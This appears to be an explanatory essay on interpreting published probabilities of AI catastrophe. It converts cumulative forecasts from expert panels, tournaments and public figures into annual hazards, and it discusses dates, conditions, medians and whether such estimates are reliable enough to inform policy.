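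In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) argues that this confusion has led writers to exaggerate the value of reducing existential risk. His main example is Bostrom's claim about a future in which a billion people live on Earth at any one time for another billion years, or about 10¹⁶ lives in total. Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives (10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸).

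Thorstad accepts the multiplication but thinks the claim is misleading, because the reduction has to be in cumulative risk over the whole billion years. Humanity would have to survive ten million centuries in a row. If the risk is the same in every century, it must be below about two in a million per century for humanity to have even a one in a hundred million chance of doing that. Many people who worry about existential risk put it at 15–20% for this century. So a reduction that sounds tiny would require making each century about a hundred thousand times safer. Thorstad adds that people alive today may be able to make this century safer but have much less control over the risk a thousand centuries from now.

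If the risk of extinction is 20% in every century, humanity would survive about four more centuries on average. Removing this century's risk completely would raise that only to five, because the risk would still be 20% in every century after that.

The usual reply is that the risk may not stay that high. According to the *time of perils* hypothesis, humanity is in an unusually dangerous period, after which the risk will fall to a permanently low level. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and zero for the rest of a million years. Removing this century's risk then adds 2,000 centuries on average, because it raises humanity's chance of surviving all 10,000 centuries from 80% to 100%.

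The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) argues in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* that the hypothesis doesn't have to be likely for the reply to work. In the example, someone who gives the hypothesis a 1% chance, and otherwise expects a 20% risk in every century, would still expect to gain about 21 centuries from removing this century's risk. Thorstad mostly sets the hypothesis aside in this paper, having criticised it elsewhere.

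The disagreement is therefore largely about how likely the risk is to fall, and how far. If it fell to 1% a century, removing this century's 20% risk would add only about 20 centuries, which is not an enormous gain. Humanity's long history arguably suggests that the normal level of risk is low, and the risk might return to that level. But new technology is the main reason to think that the risk is high now, and people may keep inventing dangerous technologies.

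How much a safer transition to very powerful AI would reduce cumulative risk depends partly on whether the danger is a step risk or a state risk. If nearly all of the danger comes from the transition, making it safer reduces the cumulative risk from AI by almost as much as it reduces the risk in that period. If people would still face a similar danger every century afterwards, a safe transition would protect them only until the next century.

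## Reading published estimates of AI catastrophe

Most published forecasts of AI catastrophe give the cumulative risk by one or more dates, and few give an annual hazard. To learn whether the forecasters expect the danger to grow, a reader has to work out the annual hazards from the cumulative figures.

### One panel, several hazards

In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel, the same one that raised its forecast of AI's effect on society, how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios. In the slow-progress scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid-progress scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

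| Period | Slow: risk by end of period | Slow: hazard per year | Rapid: risk by end of period | Rapid: hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 to 2030 | 0.08% | 0.02% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 2031–2050 | 1% | 0.05% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 2051–2100 | 2% | 0.02% | 10% | 0.1% |

The hazards come from the conversion formula, assuming a constant hazard within each period. In the rapid scenario, for example, the cumulative risk grows by 4 percentage points between the end of 2030 and the end of 2050. The chance of reaching 2031 without a catastrophe is 99%, so the hazard for those twenty years is 4/99 = 4.04%, or about 0.2% a year.

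The experts' figures for rapid progress imply that the hazard stays level until 2050 and then falls by about half. With slow progress, the implied hazard more than doubles after 2030 and falls back after 2050. The rise in the cumulative figures from 1% to 5% to 10% therefore doesn't mean that the experts expect the danger to keep growing.

The institute describes the risk as roughly five times as high with rapid progress as with slow. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but the risk by 2030 is more than twelve times as high. In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves policymakers and society less time to adapt. Some forecasters also expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before anything killed a tenth of humanity, which could be one reason the hazard levels off.

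The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' estimates, with no scenario specified, as 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. Combining these with the estimates for slow and rapid progress shows what conservation of expected evidence would require of a single expert who held all of them. Suppose she thinks progress will be either slow or rapid, with nothing in between. If she gives rapid progress a 25% chance, her risk by 2050 is 25% × 5% + 75% × 1% = 2%, and her risk by 2030 is about 0.3%, which matches the published figures.

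If 2030 ends with rapid progress and no catastrophe, her credence in a catastrophe by 2050 will rise from 2% to about 4%. If progress has been slow, it will fall to about 0.9%. Knowing this today gives her no reason to change her current estimate.

The panel also forecast a much smaller event, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by the end of 2050. Assuming it happens, the experts gave a 25% chance that it would come by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. Multiplying by 62% gives cumulative risks of 15.5% by 2031 and 31% by 2035. The hazard is about 3% a year until the end of 2031, 5% a year until the end of 2035 and 4% a year until 2050.

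These are hazards for the *first* such event. AI could cause several, so the falling hazard after 2035 doesn't mean the experts expect fewer harmful events per year by then.

### The 2022 tournament

An earlier project by the institute, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 forecasters worked in teams and tried to persuade one another. According to Hadshar, who summarised the results on AI with the institute, they counted an event as extinction if it left fewer than 5,000 people alive. The medians for extinction caused by AI give these hazards:

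| Period | AI experts: risk by end of period | AI experts: hazard per year | Superforecasters: risk by end of period | Superforecasters: hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 to 2030 | 0.02% | 0.002% | 0.0001% | 0.00001% |
| 2031–2050 | 1.1% | 0.05% | 0.03% | 0.0015% |
| 2051–2100 | 3% | 0.04% | 0.38% | 0.007% |

The experts' hazard rises about twentyfold after 2030 and then falls slightly. The superforecasters' hazard rises more than a hundredfold and then almost fivefold again. The two groups' estimates differ by a factor of 200 for the risk by 2030 but only by a factor of eight for the risk by 2100. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how soon AI could become that dangerous.

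For catastrophes that kill more than 10% of humanity, the superforecasters gave probabilities of 0.01%, 0.73% and 2.13% by the same dates. After 2050, their hazard for such a catastrophe falls slightly, from about 0.036% to 0.028% a year, even though their hazard for extinction rises.

How the tournament scored forecasters may also have affected these patterns. For dates after 2030, it used *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say, so some of the jump after 2030 could come from a change in incentives. The forecasters who scored best tended to give lower risk estimates.

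The two surveys' estimates can't be compared directly because they cover different lengths of time. The experts in 2022 gave a 0.35% chance of a catastrophe killing more than 10% of people by 2030, and a 5% chance by 2050. The experts in 2026 gave 0.3% and 2%. By the time of the second survey, nearly four of the years before 2031 had passed without such a catastrophe. Someone who had spread 0.35% evenly up to the end of 2030 would have had only about 0.2% left by mid-2026, so an answer of 0.3% would mean that they had become more worried about the remaining years.

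We can't say that this happened, because the two groups were different. About thirty AI experts answered the question in 2022, whereas *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports 339 experts on the newer panel.

### What the medians can hide

A group's median for one date may come from a different person than its median for another date. Suppose three people forecast a catastrophe over two decades:

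| | Risk by end of first decade | Risk by end of second decade | Hazard in first decade | Hazard in second decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 4% | 5% | 4% | 1.0% |
| Forecaster B | 1% | 9% | 1% | 8.1% |
| Forecaster C | 2.5% | 3% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| Median risk | 2.5% | 5% | 2.5% | 2.6% |

The medians imply an almost level hazard, which none of the three expects. The same could be true of the level hazard in the rapid scenario. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in their panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Finding out how many experts expect a rising hazard would require calculating the hazard separately for each expert.

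Rounding matters too, because people tend to give round answers such as 1%, 5% or 10%. If the median for 2030 in the rapid scenario were 0.6% instead of 1%, the hazard would rise after 2030, from about 0.13% to 0.23% a year.

Ambiguous dates have a similar effect. "By 2031" could mean by the start or the end of that year. If the panel's dates for the smaller event refer to the start of the year, the hazard for the first few years is 3.6% instead of 3%. For the larger catastrophe, deaths may take up to five years to reach the threshold, so a disaster could begin in one period and be counted in the next.

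### Disagreements that come from the question

Hubinger put the chance of human extinction at more than 10% within "the next decade", which ends in 2036. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes him correctly but later describes this as a greater than 10% chance that AI will destroy us by 2030. If the annual risk is constant, 10% over ten years is about 1% a year, whereas 10% by the end of 2030 is about 2.4% a year. A reader who saw only the second version would think Hubinger put the risk over the next few years at more than twice what his figure implies.

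Two estimates can also look different when their average annual hazards are the same. Hadshar lists the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 estimate of a 10% risk of existential catastrophe from AI by 2120 and Carlsmith's 2021 estimate of 5% by 2070. Each averages about 0.1% a year, and Ord's total is twice as high because it covers about twice as many years. Ord and Carlsmith could still disagree about which years are the most dangerous.

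Different definitions of the event can cause much larger gaps. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported that experts saw a one-in-five chance, within five years, of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing mass harm "that could kill millions". That is about seventy times the panel's 0.3% for a catastrophe by 2030. But *Prioritizing risks from AI*, the study behind the report, counted an outcome as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did intangible harm on the scale of civilization, so a cyberattack that killed nobody would count if it cost more than $100 billion.

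The panel's smaller event has the same $100 billion threshold, and the panel's experts gave it about a 15% chance by the end of 2031, so the two groups are fairly close here. The study's 272 experts also gave separate probabilities for 24 kinds of risk, assuming business as usual. They put 18 of these above 10%, so their probability that at least one would occur should be higher than their probability for any single risk.

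The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports forecasts from 22 people who were either concerned or sceptical about AI risk. The two groups disagreed widely about the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, which the concerned group put at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%. They nearly agreed when the question covered a broader set of harms over the next 1,000 years, with the concerned group giving 40% and the sceptics 30%. The sceptics evidently thought AI could go badly wrong, but mostly later or in less extreme ways. This difference in timing and severity still matters a great deal to anyone deciding what to do this decade.

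The best-known people in AI safety tend to give higher figures. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit for leaders in work on existential risk estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median answer was 25% and their mean was 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. The question covered any cause, and respondents could count a future in which AI took control but nobody died. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment.

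The institute's panel gave a 10% chance by 2100 in the rapid scenario, but only for a catastrophe that AI causes and that kills more than a tenth of humanity. It gave 15% for such a catastrophe from any cause. The remaining gap is partly due to who answered, since people who attend such a summit usually already think the risk is serious. The gap doesn't measure how much the two groups would disagree about the same event.

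Spreading the summit's 25% evenly over the rest of the century gives an annual hazard of about 0.4%. But its median respondent thought AI would be able to do more than 90% of today's jobs by 2033. If 20 of the 25 points fell in 2031–2040, the annual hazard in that decade would be over 2%. We can't tell from the total alone which distribution is closer to what the respondents believe.

### Conditions that drop out

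Nikola Jurkovic works at METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems for serious risks. On 26 November 2026 he published a warning to his family. Faisal (2026), in *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Faces a 'Coin Toss' on Survival by 2030*, quotes him as saying that unless developers substantially and deliberately slow down, the chance of AI destroying or disempowering humanity before the end of 2030 is "similar to that of a coin toss". The Deccan Chronicle headline *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026) leaves out the condition about slowing down.

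It could make a large difference. If Jurkovic thought a slowdown was 50% likely and would reduce the risk to 10%, his overall probability would be 30%. If a slowdown then happened and he announced 10%, the headlines might say that he had changed his mind, although he would be giving the figure he had held for that case all along. (The 50% and 10% are invented, as he doesn't appear to have given figures for either.)

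Jurkovic also gave a 5–20% chance that people would be unable to celebrate the holidays at the end of 2027. If we treat this as the same event under the same condition, someone who agreed with his 50% estimate for the end of 2030 could expect the hazard either to rise or to fall. If the chance by the end of 2027 is 5%, the hazard would have to rise from about 5% a year to 19% a year for the total chance to reach 50%. If the chance is 20%, the hazard would fall from about 18% a year to 15%.

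The 2022 tournament shows how a conditional estimate can look like a change of mind. In a survey afterward, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070. Superforecasters who answered this survey had earlier given a median probability of 0.225% to extinction from AI by 2100, but gave extinction 1% when they assumed AGI. The experts' figures were 2% and 6%. These people had not necessarily become more worried, because the second question ruled out the possibility that AGI would arrive after 2070 or never. It also did not define extinction or limit it to extinction caused by AI.

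The superforecasters' median estimates were 0.225% for extinction from AI and 1% for extinction from AI given AGI by 2070. A superforecaster who held both would have to put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 22.5% or less, since 22.5% × 1% = 0.225%. One who held both but thought AGI more likely than that would be making the mistake that Carlsmith found in his own 5% estimate.

Many public figures give estimates with no end date, which makes them impossible to convert or compare in this way. Besides Amodei's and Hinton's figures, Axios lists about 20% for Elon Musk and 99.99% for the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) reports that Hinton also called 10% "not unreasonable" in a BBC interview.

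People who cite an estimate sometimes add a date that the original lacked. Amodei's 25% was for things going "really, really badly", but *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* describes it as the chance of human extinction within the next few decades. This version is easier to compare with other forecasts, but he may not agree with it.

### A checklist for readers

- What has to happen for the forecast to come true? Check how many people have to die, if any, and whether AI has to be the cause.
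- When does the period start and end? Replace phrases like "within ten years" with calendar dates.
- Does the figure assume anything, such as rapid progress or no slowdown?
- Is it one person's credence or the median of a group? If a group's figure has changed, did the same people answer both times?
- If there are figures for two dates, what hazard do they imply for the years between? Subtract the earlier figure from the later one, and divide by the chance of reaching the first date safely.
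- If someone's figure has gone up, are the event, the dates and the assumptions the same as before? Only then does it make sense to ask what new evidence changed their mind.

Hubinger's 10% and Jurkovic's 50% differ in outcome, deadline and conditions. Hubinger gave the chance that all humans die by 2036, without stating a condition. Jurkovic included disempowerment, stopped at the end of 2030 and assumed no major slowdown. One person could hold both views, for example by expecting a slowdown or thinking that disempowerment usually leaves people alive.

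### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

Hinton told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is making a wild guess. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case for this view in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in three ways, and that none of them works for AI existential risk.

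Nobody can estimate the risk of extinction from AI by counting similar cases, as car insurers do, because nothing in the past is similar enough. Scientists can use theory to calculate the risk from asteroids, because they understand the physics and have seen thousands of small impacts, but there is no comparable theory of how people will develop and govern AI. Estimates of AI risk therefore rest on personal judgment, which varies widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it below 0.12%.

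A good track record doesn't prove that a forecaster is right about rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives an estimate below 1%. Showing reliably that this forecaster is worse would take about a hundred million forecasts under a common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. A forecaster could therefore predict elections very well and still exaggerate tiny risks a thousandfold without anyone noticing.

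They also suspect that the published figures are too high, partly because people who fear AI are more likely to work on AI safety or take up forecasting. They don't object to such forecasts as an academic exercise, but they worry that governments will use the numbers to justify burdensome restrictions on AI that the forecasters can't defend to the public.

The available evidence on the tournament's accuracy partly supports them. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute checked 38 of the tournament's short-term questions and found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall, and that both underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reaches a similar conclusion about the last eighteen months and finds that superforecasters were among those who underestimated progress the most.

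This is a reason to raise one's probability that powerful AI will arrive soon, but it is much weaker evidence about how dangerous that AI will be. A superforecaster who held the median views from 2022 and became sure of AGI by 2070 should move from about 0.2% to 1%. Moving above 1% would require evidence about the danger itself, and a record of predicting AI progress can't show whether the 1% was reasonable.

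Lohn instead objects that a single probability hides how much the forecaster doesn't know. He imagines that you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. From these, you might estimate the chance of a star as 1/3. But you only know that one of the six sides has a star, and up to four could. Lohn calls the 1/6 your *Belief* and the 4/6 the *Plausibility* of a star, and the gap between them measures your ignorance.

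An expert who puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 25% may have strong evidence on both sides or almost none. Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for the probability but also ask how strong the evidence is on each side.

He acknowledges that the answers would still be guesses, and combining them is difficult. In one of his examples, two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. Their combined Belief in a catastrophe is 32% if they know nothing about how to assign the remaining probability, but 3% or 4%, depending on the combination rule, if they assign it all to safety.

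A forecaster could also express ignorance by saying how much she expects her credence to move, and when. Two people at 10% should both expect a total movement of 0.09, measured as the sum of squared changes, by the time the question is settled. Someone who thinks tests in the next few years will show how dangerous AI is should expect much of that movement soon, while someone who thinks nothing more can be learned before the catastrophe or the deadline should expect his credence to fall slowly, with a small chance of a jump to 100%.

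Stating dates and conditions doesn't make a guess more accurate, and it can make the guess look more scientific than it is. The panel's 0.02% a year resembles a life insurer's figure, but insurers have records of millions of deaths, and nobody has seen an AI catastrophe of this size. The hazards calculated above show what a group's answers imply, but they are poor estimates of the actual danger in any year.

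Dates and conditions still help readers compare estimates, even accurate ones. Someone who hears "one in five" from one survey and "0.3%" from another can use them to find out whether the experts disagree, without deciding whether either group is right. Narayanan and Kapoor have good reason to reject a policy whose only support is a survey average, but dating the average is still useful because people will quote it anyway.

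Their scepticism also applies to low estimates. A reader of their essay pointed out that if the risk is this uncertain, they can't be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary. They want policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible, and the reader replied that policies should also work if the risk is high. Separate figures for slow and rapid progress help because a government can assess how a policy would perform in each case without first deciding which is more likely.

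Harford doubts that exchanging p(doom) estimates is a good way to start a serious conversation. He describes planners at a mainframe company who carefully forecast demand for computing power but never considered that people might want it in laptops and game consoles. An accurate estimate of a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2100 could be just as unhelpful to a government that didn't know whether to prepare for cyberattacks or a loss of control over AI, or whether the danger would come in the 2030s or the 2080s. Forecasts for several dates and kinds of harm would at least address those questions.

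Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects, because people can check them and see who forecasts well. (Narayanan also co-wrote the panel's working paper with Murphy.) The panel's forecasts of a smaller harm event fall between these and forecasts of extinction. By the end of 2031, we will know whether AI has killed 50 people or done $100 billion of damage in a single event, and Harford thinks we may learn something about larger losses from smaller ones. Still, a forecaster who correctly predicted a costly cyberattack would not have shown much skill at predicting extinction.

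Consistency is easier to check than accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) introduces a dashboard on which several leading AI models forecast catastrophic risks every week. According to Harford, the models put the chance that AI kills around a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. Because these end dates stay fixed, researchers could apply Augenblick and Rabin's movement test to the weekly figures and check whether the average change is zero. They would have to allow for the institute replacing old models with new ones, which changes the forecaster. Passing both tests wouldn't show that the forecasts were accurate, since a model that forecast 50% every week would pass until the question was settled.
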